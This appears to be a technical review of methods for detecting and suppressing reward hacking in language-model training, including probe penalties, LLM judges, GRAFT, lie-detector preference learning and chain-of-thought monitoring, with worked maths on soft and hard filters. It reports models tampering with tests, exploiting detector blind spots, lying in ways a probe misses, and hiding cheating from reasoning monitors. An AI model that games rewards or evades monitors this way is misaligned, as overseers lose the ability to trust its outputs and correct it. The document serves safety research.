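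### Why the probe penalty stopped working

The probe penalty was the most successful of the realistic designs in December 2025 and one of the least successful in November 2026, by which time several things had changed.

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 200 steps, 3 seeds | 400 steps, 10 seeds |
| Probe's training data | tampered and honest answers to similar problems | deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance on other tasks |
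| Type of probe | logistic regression, layer 34 | attention-based, layer 22 |
| Ability to rank tampered answers above honest ones (1 is perfect) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Outcome of the probe penalty | no run out of 3 dominated by tampering | most runs dominated by tampering |

The training data is probably the main reason. For the first probe, the team collected tampered answers from models that had already learned to exploit the loophole. A developer who doesn't yet know about the loophole could not do this. In the 2026 paper, the team also built a probe this way, using answers from three earlier runs without a detector. It caught 92% of tampered answers before training and suppressed tampering when used as a penalty.

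Repeating the same three runs with the later probe in place produced zero drift. In runs with seven new seeds, which presented the problems in a different order, drift reached −0.32 even though tampering remained suppressed. The December study didn't measure drift, so its successful probe may also have been losing accuracy unnoticed.

The first probe was probably also stricter than its threshold suggests. It was only 80% accurate during penalty runs with almost no tampering, so it must have flagged about one in five honest answers. By the rough calculation above, its dominance was about 0.55, twice that of the later probe at its usual threshold.

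The judges also differed between the two studies. The first was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example of cheating. It caught 85% to 95% of tampered answers in training but was right only about half the time overall, so it must have raised many false alarms. The later judge was not told about the loophole and caught 67% of tampered answers before training, with few false alarms. The second study was therefore a harder and more realistic test, with less aggressive detectors. We can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from longer training, because neither study ran the old probe for 400 steps.

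An interim version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, covered the coding and medical tasks and still reported that the best designs matched training without a loophole. The November 2026 paper concludes that no design fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance.

### Medical advice and biographies

The researchers used what they had learned from the coding task to improve the detectors in two other environments. In both, they lowered the threshold and replaced some difficult prompts with easier ones. They also switched the probe from penalties to screening and chose a more capable judge model.

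In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions, each with a leading question attached. Half of the leading questions suggest a wrong diagnosis. An answer that agrees with a physician's gets a reward of 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient gets 0.5. Agreeing with a mistaken patient therefore gets less reward than the correct answer but more than other wrong answers, and training without a detector made it more common.

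The first version of the probe had no effect. The improved version reduced this sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the incentive, but lowered medical accuracy by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced it by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. The researchers removed one improvement at a time and found that each had contributed.

The improved probe was still inaccurate. Lowering its threshold had raised its detection rate from 18% to 75%, but it also flagged 48% of acceptable answers. Such heavy screening contributed to failures in the 2025 coding runs. It may have done less harm here because a missed violation receives only half the reward of a good answer. In the coding task, a missed violation receives the same reward as a correct solution and seven times the reward of an honest failure.

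In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. It earns points for writing quality, the share of its claims that a reference article supports, and the number of claims, which counts double. Models learned to fill their paragraphs with invented dates and names. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 on test prompts.

| | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
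| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the double weight | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| First probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge eliminated the behaviour, reducing it by 86.2 percentage points. Its lower threshold and more capable model accounted for most of the gain. Suppressing the violation didn't fully restore correctness, which remained well below the level achieved by training without the double weight.

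The improved probe achieved a reduction of only 9 points. It caught 68% of violations in the researchers' test data but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking spread. Screening and easier prompts had both helped in the medical environment, but here they made the results slightly worse. Neither design could do much because most violations went undetected.

These mixed results are more modest than those in the earlier ICML abstract, where Wong and colleagues reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The November text reports that some of the designs brought hacking back to its level before training.

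### A detector that hardly ever misses

*Countdown-Code* removes most of the uncertainty about detection. Its model must combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can cheat only by editing the test file or the problem. A file comparison reveals either edit.

The mitigation experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was first trained on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating. After reinforcement learning with no penalty, the Qwen model cheated in over 96% of its answers.

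An honest solution received a reward of 1 and a failure 0, while a detected cheat received 1 minus a flat penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Cheating stayed below 20% with all three penalties, and larger penalties worked better. The share of problems the model solved honestly rose throughout training. A detected cheat still received more than an honest failure, so cheating would be rewarded even with a perfect detector. Honest work has a higher expected reward only once the model solves more than 75%, 50% or 25% of problems, respectively. Those levels seem to have been within reach on the training data, since the best version of the model solved about 78%.

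The researchers produced that version by filtering the cheating solutions out of the training examples before reinforcement learning began. Cheating then stayed near zero without any penalty. Unlike screening, this filtering happens once, on a fixed set of examples, before the model can adapt. It also depends on the model not discovering the cheat by itself. Of the eight models that the team trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two discovered it. On the LeetCode task, Qwen3-4B found the loophole in every run without having seen any examples of it, so filtering its earlier training data would probably not have helped.

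*Countdown-Code* also tested instructing the model not to change the tests. This stopped the cheating faster than penalties did, but the stricter wording reduced honest solutions to zero, and the milder wording left them at about 40%. The paper did not test screening during reinforcement learning, so its results show that a penalty can work when detection is near-perfect, but not that it works better than a filter.

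### One small model and all-or-nothing runs

All the direct comparisons use Qwen3-4B answering without a written chain of reasoning. Wong and colleagues caution that larger models may find more sophisticated ways to evade detectors, and that real loopholes will be more varied and harder to label. Outside the coding task, the conclusions about screening rely on one probe in each of two environments, and the two probes gave opposite results.

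Small differences are also hard to measure. In the coding task, a run usually ends with either almost no tampering or a great deal of it, so ten seeds provide little more than ten yes-or-no results. Four failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 12% and 74%. The December result for the probe penalty, no failures in three runs, is compatible with a rate as high as 71%.

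## Detectors with blind spots

In the LeetCode experiments, simulated detectors with random errors performed better than real detectors of similar accuracy. An average detection rate can't show this difference because it describes the violations a model produces before training, and training changes which kinds it produces.

Suppose a model can break a rule in five equally common ways, each worth 3 points more than complying. Each detector in this table catches 80% of violations on average and wrongly flags 10% of compliant outputs.

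| Detection rates for the five kinds | Average | Lowest | Deterring penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 4.3 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 20% | 80% | 20% | 30 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 80% | 0% | none |

An optimiser that can tell the kinds of violation apart will settle on the one that the detector catches least often. The formula for the deterring penalty must therefore use the worst-case detection rate instead of the average. In the second row, the penalty must be seven times as large, and a compliant policy then loses 3 points per output to false alarms. In the third row, neither a penalty nor a filter helps, as in the two-option example where the detector always misses one kind of violation.

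A developer can estimate the average from a sample of violations. Estimating the worst case is much harder because it requires examples of every kind of violation the model might learn to produce, including kinds nobody has thought of.

### One kind of cheating replaces another

Ward and colleagues tested both designs against blind spots in October 2026, in their paper on a training method called GRAFT. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can cheat by substituting a test that always passes, by deleting the check that it has used each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The detector caught every substituted test and nothing else.

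Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of answers. It substituted tests on 2.0% of answers and deleted checks on 1.6%. The detector caught the substitutions, which were a little over 40% of the cheating. After training with a penalty, the model never substituted a test, but it deleted the check on about 26% of answers. The result was similar at every penalty size the researchers tried.

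The developer would have had no sign of this. Ward and colleagues ranked the other methods they tested by visible reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating, using only what a developer could measure. The penalty ranked first, although the model it produced cheated on 28% of answers. Violations that the detector missed had become about ten times as common as before training.

This experiment did not include a filter, but the researchers also compared filtering with penalties in six toy environments, using the very small model SmolLM2-135M. The last column below is calculated from their reported violation rates before training.

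| Task | Violation | What the detector misses | Starting detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | answers without "indeed" | 81% |
| Answer questions about cities | the same | the same | 59% |
| Answer questions about objects | the same | answers whose only such word is "indeed" | 20% |
| Answer in a given persona | flattery, such as "lovely" | answers without "beautiful" | 33% |
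| Repeat a phrase once | repeating it more than once | repeats with other words in between | 33% |
| Sort a list | copying the list unsorted | copies with commas or other text in between | 30% |

On average across the six tasks, both designs nearly eliminated the detectable violations but left high rates of undetectable ones. The addition task is close to the 80% example above, and the penalty still failed on it.

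The researchers adjusted the environments until penalties failed, so the penalty's failure is expected. They did not require filtering to fail, so its failure is better evidence that the problem affects both designs. Neither result measures how often real detectors have such blind spots.

### Training the violation into parameters that are later removed

GRAFT uses the detector to decide which parts of the model learn from an answer, while leaving the reward alone. It has five steps:

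1. Freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Together they add about 0.7% to the size of Qwen3-8B.
2. Have the model write answers with both adapters switched on, and reward the answers as if there were no detector.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged answers. Update only the forget adapter on flagged ones, at double strength.
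4. Alongside this, train the model with the forget adapter switched off on a separate "anchor" task that offers no way to cheat. This teaches the rest of the model to work alone.
5. Delete the forget adapter when training ends.

The earlier four-program example shows why this does not reward evasion. Like screening, GRAFT calculates the group mean from unflagged answers, which gives 2.5. But it also trains on the flagged violation, which has the same advantage as the missed one, +1.0. The contrast between them is therefore zero, compared with 1.0 under screening and 3.0 under the penalty. A flagged answer changes only half of the new parameters, so GRAFT doubles its updates. Otherwise, training would reinforce detected cheating less than undetected cheating.

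The net push towards violating is +2.0, higher than with no detector. The model cheats freely during training, so the method works only if deleting the forget adapter removes the cheating.

In the Countdown-Code experiment, deleting one of the model's two adapters removed most of the cheating. With both adapters on, the model substituted tests on up to 38% of answers. After the deletion, it cheated on 1.6%, less than before training, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than the base model. Deleting an adapter isn't enough by itself. When the researchers let every answer update both adapters, the model still cheated on about 22% of answers after they deleted one.

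It is less obvious why deletion removes violations that the detector never flagged. The question hardly arose in the Countdown-Code experiment, because the model already earned full reward from substituted tests and had little to gain from other ways of cheating. But in some toy environments, the model produced undetectable violations throughout training, and deletion reduced those too. Perhaps the forget adapter had learned from flagged violations to cheat in general, so the retain adapter learned little new from undetected ones. Ward and colleagues offer versions of this explanation but say their evidence for it is limited.

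### Lower recall

The toy detectors caught every violation outside their blind spots. In a further test, the researchers made them flag only 50%, 25% or 10% of those violations, chosen at random, and compared GRAFT with a penalty of 2. At every detection rate, GRAFT led to less cheating than the penalty, but often to worse performance on the task. Even at 10%, it reduced cheating considerably in many cases.

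Random misses and blind spots affect the penalty in the object task differently. Each forbidden word adds 0.1 to the reward, up to a maximum of 0.3. If the detector flags a quarter of the violations it covers, the average penalty is 0.5, which is more than the maximum bonus. If it flags a tenth, the average penalty is 0.2, so a model that uses three of the words gains 0.1 overall. But the model can gain the same 0.1 without risk by using only "indeed", which the detector never flags, however well it detects the other words.

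A supervised experiment tested low recall on a larger scale. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing coding tasks, and half of the recordings involved cheating. They labelled a random 20% of the cheating recordings, as if a careful but expensive detector had found them. Removing the labelled recordings lowers the share of cheating in the data only from 50% to 44%. A model trained on the rest still cheated more than models trained with nearly every alternative method.

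The researchers also tested the models with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks, and so did a model trained on data after a perfect filter had removed all the cheating. Without that prompt, most models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, which is too few for a useful comparison. The experiment did not test a blind spot, because the detector's misses were random. It used one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

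### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT fails when what the forget adapter learns from flagged violations does not generalize to violations the detector misses. In the addition task, the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable violations, so that the detector no longer caught the most common kind. The final model then cheated about 60% of the time.

It can also fail to teach the task. If the model starts cheating on every answer during training, there are no honest answers left to reinforce. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where the penalty did slightly better because it discouraged cheating. Honest answers also update both adapters, so deleting one can remove some useful skill.

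In the toy environments, the researchers had no separate anchor task that was free of cheating, so they trained the retain adapter on the original task with a penalty of 2 for flagged answers. These anchor samples made up a fifth of each batch, so the final model had some exposure to the detector. Without them, performance on the task fell to nearly zero in two environments. The researchers also used only simple programs as detectors in reinforcement learning, so we don't know how GRAFT would work with an LLM judge.

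### A lie detector at the labelling stage

The toy detectors were built with blind spots. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a real probe and used training to expose its weaknesses. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the problem, and the deceptive one says everything is normal.

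The study assumes that ordinary labellers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while experts always prefer the truth. A probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flags possible lies, which go to an expert. A truthful answer scores 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. These scores determine how likely the simulated labeller is to prefer each answer, and the model then trains on those preferences.

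The design effectively applies a 3-point penalty to detected lies at the labelling stage. The lies stay in the data as examples of what not to say, and the detector isn't used again. Experts correct the false alarms, so truthful answers lose no points.

If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, lying earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth once t exceeds one third. A detector that caught half of all lies would therefore be good enough to discourage lying if its misses were random. But models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below about 70%. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, while another trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time.

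These models had learned which lies the detector missed. They must have found wordings that the probe scored as truthful, because it always read the original model's activations, and shifting their own would have had no effect. Under very weak KL regularisation, every answer started with "Responding with caution" and then gave a vague initial report. A better reward model made the problem worse. When Cundy and Gleave trained one on the exact scores, GRPO needed a detection rate about 15 percentage points higher to produce honest models.

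KL regularisation mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, models with weak regularisation told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and stronger regularisation reduced deception towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91%, the strength of regularisation made much less difference.

Cundy and Gleave also trained models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from the labelled pairs and never scores the model's own answers. At realistic detection rates, these models lied less than 25% of the time, and the strength of the KL regularisation made no significant difference. One model trained with an 82% detector lied 15% of the time.

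GRPO and DPO used the same labels, but GRPO can try different wordings. It samples eight answers to each prompt and reinforces those the reward model rates highly, while DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per prompt. DPO's deception rate rose gradually as the labels favoured lies more often, which suggests that it learned how often lies were favoured but not which ones.

We can't tell from the study how much DPO's caution reduces the usefulness of answers, because the dataset doesn't measure usefulness. DPO usually trains models less effectively than methods that explore. The results also come from one dataset and from models already trained to be honest.

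False alarms can also reveal a blind spot. In a preliminary variant without expert review, every flagged answer scored −1, whether it was a lie or not. Skipping review would save 48,600 expert reviews in the paper's example, and the variant worked about as well as the version with review at detection rates of 80% to 90%. Above 90%, some deception returned. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the many false alarms there taught the reward model what the detector reacts to.

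### Penalising a model's written reasoning

A detector can also have a blind spot because it reads only part of what the model does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) studied a coding model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The detector read only the reasoning, not the code. When the researchers withheld the reward from flagged attempts, the model at first solved more problems honestly. Later it went on cheating at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the detector caught almost none of it.

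The researchers also used the detector to filter finished answers from a model that had never trained against it. This model still wrote openly about cheating, so the filter kept the rate of delivered cheating low. The penalised model's rate rose quickly after about the first quarter of training. But midway through training, the unpenalised model often couldn't produce an acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

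Later work suggests that penalties on reasoning don't always have this effect. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* that the effect depends on whether the rewards for the reasoning and for the final output conflict. If cheating raises the output reward and writing about cheating lowers the reasoning reward, the model can earn both only by cheating without writing about it. A reward for writing in capital letters creates no such conflict, because the model can write about its cheating in capitals. In their two test environments, only conflicting rewards made reasoning much harder to monitor. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

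*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalising only final outputs can still make a model's reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Training can also reinforce such reasoning because it makes a safe-looking output more likely.

Developers have also accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one error at Anthropic affected about 8% of chains of thought. OpenAI investigated its own similar errors and concluded that they had probably done no substantial harm. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the additional concern the errors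 would otherwise have caused.

Newer models may reach this blind spot more easily. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also found that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

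### Making missed violations harder to exploit

The same precautions help with both filters and penalties. One is to limit exploration, since a model can't exploit a blind spot it never finds. In the Countdown-Code experiment, each training step used about 1,000 answers, so a violation that made up 1.6% of them would have appeared about 16 times in the first step. A violation that started at one in a million answers would have had only about a one-in-five chance of appearing at all in 200 steps. Learning from fixed data, as DPO does, also limits exploration, but it gives up some of the benefits of reinforcement learning.

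Another approach is to keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem honestly 1% of the time and cheats undetectably 1.6% of the time. Both earn 1 point, and failures earn nothing. The table uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

| KL coefficient | Honest solutions | Undetected cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 1.6% | 97.4% |
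| 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 93.2% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 61% | 0.2% |

A strong KL penalty keeps cheating rare, but it holds back honest solutions in the same proportion because both earn the same reward. It works better on problems the model can already solve, where honest solutions are much more common than cheating from the start. Ward and colleagues used no KL penalty in the Countdown-Code experiment. They used a coefficient of 0.05 in the toy environments, where hard filters and soft penalties both failed anyway. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for frontier models, since developers now train reasoning models with very low coefficients.

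A developer can also combine detectors with unrelated errors, as in a search over many candidates. But if the detectors share even a small blind spot that the model can find, the worst-case detection rate is still zero.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that supports combining detectors. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws when the detector read only the code, and to argue that the flaw was harmless when the detector also read the reasoning. When it faced both detectors, it could not use its reasoning to do better without alerting the one that read the reasoning. The essay also cites the suggestion that OpenAI's model might have solved more problems honestly if its detector had read the code as well as the reasoning.

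The last precaution is to keep one detector out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of training methods produce a misaligned model, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer penalises failing the test during training, and misaligned models can easily learn to pass it, a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains without the test, discards each model that fails and tries another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This second approach is a hard filter that redraws, applied to whole models, and the formula for redrawing gives the same 50% with v = 0.9, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

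The filter works here because nothing in training has pushed the models towards the test's blind spots. Its value depends on how good the test is and how common aligned models are. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A developer who uses each result to choose the next training method also gradually optimises against the test. A detector kept in reserve can't be used to improve training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some detectors are more useful in training and others in reserve.

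The reserve detector must also have different weaknesses from the one used in training. In the LeetCode experiments, judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy as the one used in training. A different kind of check is safer. Ward and colleagues found the deleted checks because they ran each solution against a copy of the original test that the model could not edit.

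## Soft filters and graded penalties: how they work

A soft filter keeps an output with detector score s with probability k(s). A hard filter is the special case in which k(s) drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold. In other soft filters, k(s) decreases gradually.

### Three forms of soft filter

The most literal soft filter decides at random whether to keep each output. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, select training examples this way. They draw candidates from a language model and accept each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the candidate's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. At β = 0.5, their usual setting, a candidate 1 point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. As β approaches zero, the rule accepts only the best candidate, and as β grows, it accepts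 nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend a larger β when the reward model is less trustworthy. If the reward is reduced by the detector's score, the same rule also filters out violations.

The developer can also multiply each example's contribution to training by k(s) instead of randomly keeping or dropping it. When a model learns to imitate the examples, one with a weight of 0.4 has the same average influence as one that the developer keeps 40% of the time, and weighting gives less noisy results. In GRPO the two methods aren't exactly equivalent, because removing an answer also changes the group's mean.

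These weights compound if a developer filters a model's outputs, trains on what is left, and then does the same with the new model's outputs. If the detector's scores stay the same, an original weight of 0.4 becomes 0.16 after two rounds and 0.064 after three. After enough rounds, soft filtering has nearly the same effect as a hard filter.

The third form multiplies an option's value by its probability of being allowed. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, 2014) uses it to plan expensive experiments. In one example, a food company wants a cookie recipe with few calories that at least 95% of tasters like. For each untested recipe, the method multiplies the expected improvement in calories by the probability that the recipe meets the taste requirement. The company then tests the recipe with the highest product. This selection rule involves no randomness,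 so the same estimates always lead to the same choice. *CompModels* (2020) traces the idea to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998. Gelbart and colleagues also use a hard filter, which requires the final recipe to meet the taste requirement with some minimum probability.

### A penalty is already a soft filter

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of the earlier formula for the best policy under KL regularisation, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β). Let a be the reference model, q any policy, and q* the policy in the formula. Writing out the definitions gives

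E_q[r] − β·KL(q‖a) = β ln Z − β·KL(q‖q*),

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in q* add up to 1. The left-hand side is what training tries to maximise. On the right, only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so q* is the unique best policy.

A flat penalty subtracts p from the reward r of every flagged output. Since exp((r − p)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(−p/β), this multiplies the weight of each flagged output by exp(−p/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged. A soft filter that keeps each flagged output with probability exp(−p/β) and keeps all unflagged outputs produces exactly the same distribution.

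A graded penalty λs corresponds in the same way to a soft filter that keeps outputs with probability k(s) = exp(−λs/β), and any soft filter k(s) corresponds to a penalty of −β ln k(s). For example, at β = 0.5, the filter that keeps outputs with probability 1 − s is equivalent to a penalty of 0.18 at a score of 0.3, 0.46 at 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.99.

A penalty would have to be infinite to reproduce a hard filter. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the example of a chatbot that must never curse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The chatbot's ideal distribution gives zero probability to every text that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

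The next table uses t = 0.8, f = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and assumes that violations and compliant outputs earn the same reward before the penalty. The percentages are the shares that the equivalent soft filter would keep.

| Penalty | Weight of flagged outputs | Violations kept | Compliant outputs kept | Odds of violation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 49% | 94% | 0.53 |
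| 1 | 0.14 | 31% | 91% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 21% | 90% | 0.24 |
| Hard filter | 0 | 20% | 90% | 0.22 |

With a penalty of 1, slightly more compliant outputs survive than under the hard filter (91.4% against 90%), but about 50% more violations survive too. If violations have a reward 0.5 higher than compliant outputs, as in the two-option example, every figure in the last column is multiplied by 2.7. The penalty of 1 then reduces the odds of a violation only to 0.92 of their original value, while the hard filter reduces them to 0.60.

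These figures also assume that the detector's verdict on a given output never changes, and that the policy can learn which outputs it flags. If the verdict varies at random each time, the policy can respond only to the average penalty. The odds of violation are then multiplied by exp(−(t − f)p/β), which is 0.25 for a penalty of 1 and 0.06 for a penalty of 2. The hard filter still multiplies them by 0.22, so a large enough penalty does better. Penalties had the same advantage earlier, when the policy had to commit before the verdict.

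A developer can aim for this distribution in several ways. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that training a model on the reference model's outputs, each weighted by exp(r/β), has the same target as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. *Q-Probe* (2024) leaves the language model unchanged and samples one of several candidates with probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β). As the number of candidates grows, the results approach the same distribution.

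Fan cautions that practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, and the difference can be large. At the KL coefficient of 0.001 that Wong and colleagues used, the formula implies that any ordinary penalty is practically identical to a hard filter, yet penalties and screening gave quite different results in their runs. The equivalence describes where training would end up if it found the best policy, and is little guide to what the model learns on the way.

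### Softening a yes-or-no detector

Suppose a detector only flags or doesn't flag, and the filter keeps flagged outputs with probability w. It then multiplies the odds of violation by

M(w) = (1 − t + tw) / (1 − f + fw).

The derivative of M with respect to w is (t − f)/(1 − f + fw)², which is positive whenever t exceeds f, that is, whenever the detector is better than chance. Increasing w then raises the odds of violation, so the hard filter (w = 0) gives the lowest odds. Randomly discarding some unflagged outputs as well doesn't help, because the odds depend only on how often the filter keeps flagged outputs relative to unflagged ones.

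Softening a filter raises the odds of violation because it readmits only flagged outputs, and violations are more common among those than among the rest. If half of the model's outputs are violations, a softer filter lets in eight more violations for each compliant output it saves. If only 1% are violations, it saves about 12 compliant outputs for each extra violation. The odds of violation still rise, but this could be worthwhile if violations do little harm.

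### Why a threshold beats a gradual filter

Most detectors give a score, so a filter can reject some outputs more often than others. The best way to do this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma applies here if all outputs are equally valuable and the model doesn't adapt to the filter.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma uses the likelihood ratio, which is the share of violations that receive a given score divided by the share of compliant outputs that receive it. If the developer will tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most α, the detection rate is highest when the filter rejects every output whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold λ and keeps every output below it. *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Tabri, 2026) proves that no other rule within that limit has a higher detection rate, including rules that reject at random.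 The best rule needs a random choice only for outputs exactly at the threshold, to bring the false-alarm rate up to α.

A simple argument shows why. Let V(s) and C(s) be the shares of violations and compliant outputs with score s, and suppose a rule rejects that score with probability φ(s), which is 1 − k(s). Its detection rate minus λ times its false-alarm rate is

Σ φ(s)·[V(s) − λC(s)].

The bracket is positive when the likelihood ratio is above λ and negative when it is below. The threshold rule therefore gives the largest possible sum, because it sets φ to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No other rule can have a higher detection rate with no more false alarms, because its sum would then be larger.

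The next table uses the probabilities from Tabri's worked example as the shares of outputs with each of three detector scores. Both rules have a false-alarm rate of 35%, but the gradual rule catches fewer violations.

| Score | Compliant outputs | Violations | Likelihood ratio | Threshold rule rejects | Gradual rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0% | 10% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | 50% | 40% |
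| High | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 100% | 90% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | | **35%** | **35%** |
| **Detection rate** | | | | **65%** | **59%** |

Among low-scoring outputs, the gradual rule rejects five compliant outputs for every two violations if the two are equally common overall. It would catch more violations with the same number of false alarms if it rejected fewer low-scoring outputs and more high-scoring ones.

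The threshold rule needs a coin toss for the middle score because there are only three scores. Without it, the false-alarm rate could be 20% or 50%, but nothing in between. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) shows that choosing between two thresholds with a weighted coin toss can achieve any combination of error rates on the straight line between the two thresholds' error rates.

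Rejecting only a random share of flagged outputs is useful with LLM judges, whose whole-number scores allow few thresholds. Wong and colleagues couldn't get one judge's false-alarm rate below 11%. Rejecting a random 45% of the outputs it flagged would have met the 5% target, but would have caught only 45% as many violations.

A soft filter can beat a hard one when the score is badly ordered. Suppose the middle and high scores in the table swapped places, giving the middle score the likelihood ratio of 2.5. A hard filter that rejects only high scores would then catch 30% of violations with a 30% false-alarm rate. A soft filter that rejects 60% of both middle and high scores would catch 48% with the same false-alarm rate. The best rule at that rate would reject all the middle scores and a third of the high ones, and catch 60%. In a case like this, the developer gains more by correcting the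 order of the scores than by softening the filter.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove a similar result for classifiers that can decline to answer when they are unsure. They consider three goals:

- minimise the total cost when each refusal has a fixed price;
- answer as often as possible while keeping the average loss on those answers below a limit;
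- minimise the average loss on answers while answering at least a given share of cases.

The same kind of rule is best for all three. The classifier answers when its expected loss is below a threshold and refuses when it is above. It may need to choose at random when the expected loss is exactly at the threshold, but not if the penalty for refusing is fixed. If we treat a refusal as a rejected output and the expected loss as the probability of a violation, this rule is a hard filter. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also arrives at likelihood-ratio thresholds for classifiers that may leave some cases undecided.

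Franc and colleagues show that such a rule needs only a score that ranks cases correctly. A detector whose scores are all twice as high as they should be works just as well if the developer also doubles the threshold.

### When rewards differ

A threshold on the detector's score rejects an excellent answer as readily as a poor one with the same score. A better answer may be worth a larger risk of a violation.

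Suppose a violation causes a known, finite amount of harm C, and the detector reports q(x), the true probability that an output x is a violation. The average value of using x is then

r(x) − C·q(x),

and the best choice is the option for which this is highest. The formula is a graded penalty whose weight is the cost of a violation. The table applies it to three options. The hard filter removes options with a violation probability above 20%, and the soft filter keeps each option with probability 1 − q. Both then choose the highest reward among the options that remain.

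| Option or rule | Reward | Probability of violation | Value if C = 2 | Value if C = 5 | Value if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 1.0 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.90 | **0.80** |
| Moderate option | 1.5 | 10% | 1.30 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| Bold option | 3.0 | 50% | **2.00** | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| Hard filter | | | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Soft filter, average | | | 1.63 | 0.74 | −0.74 |

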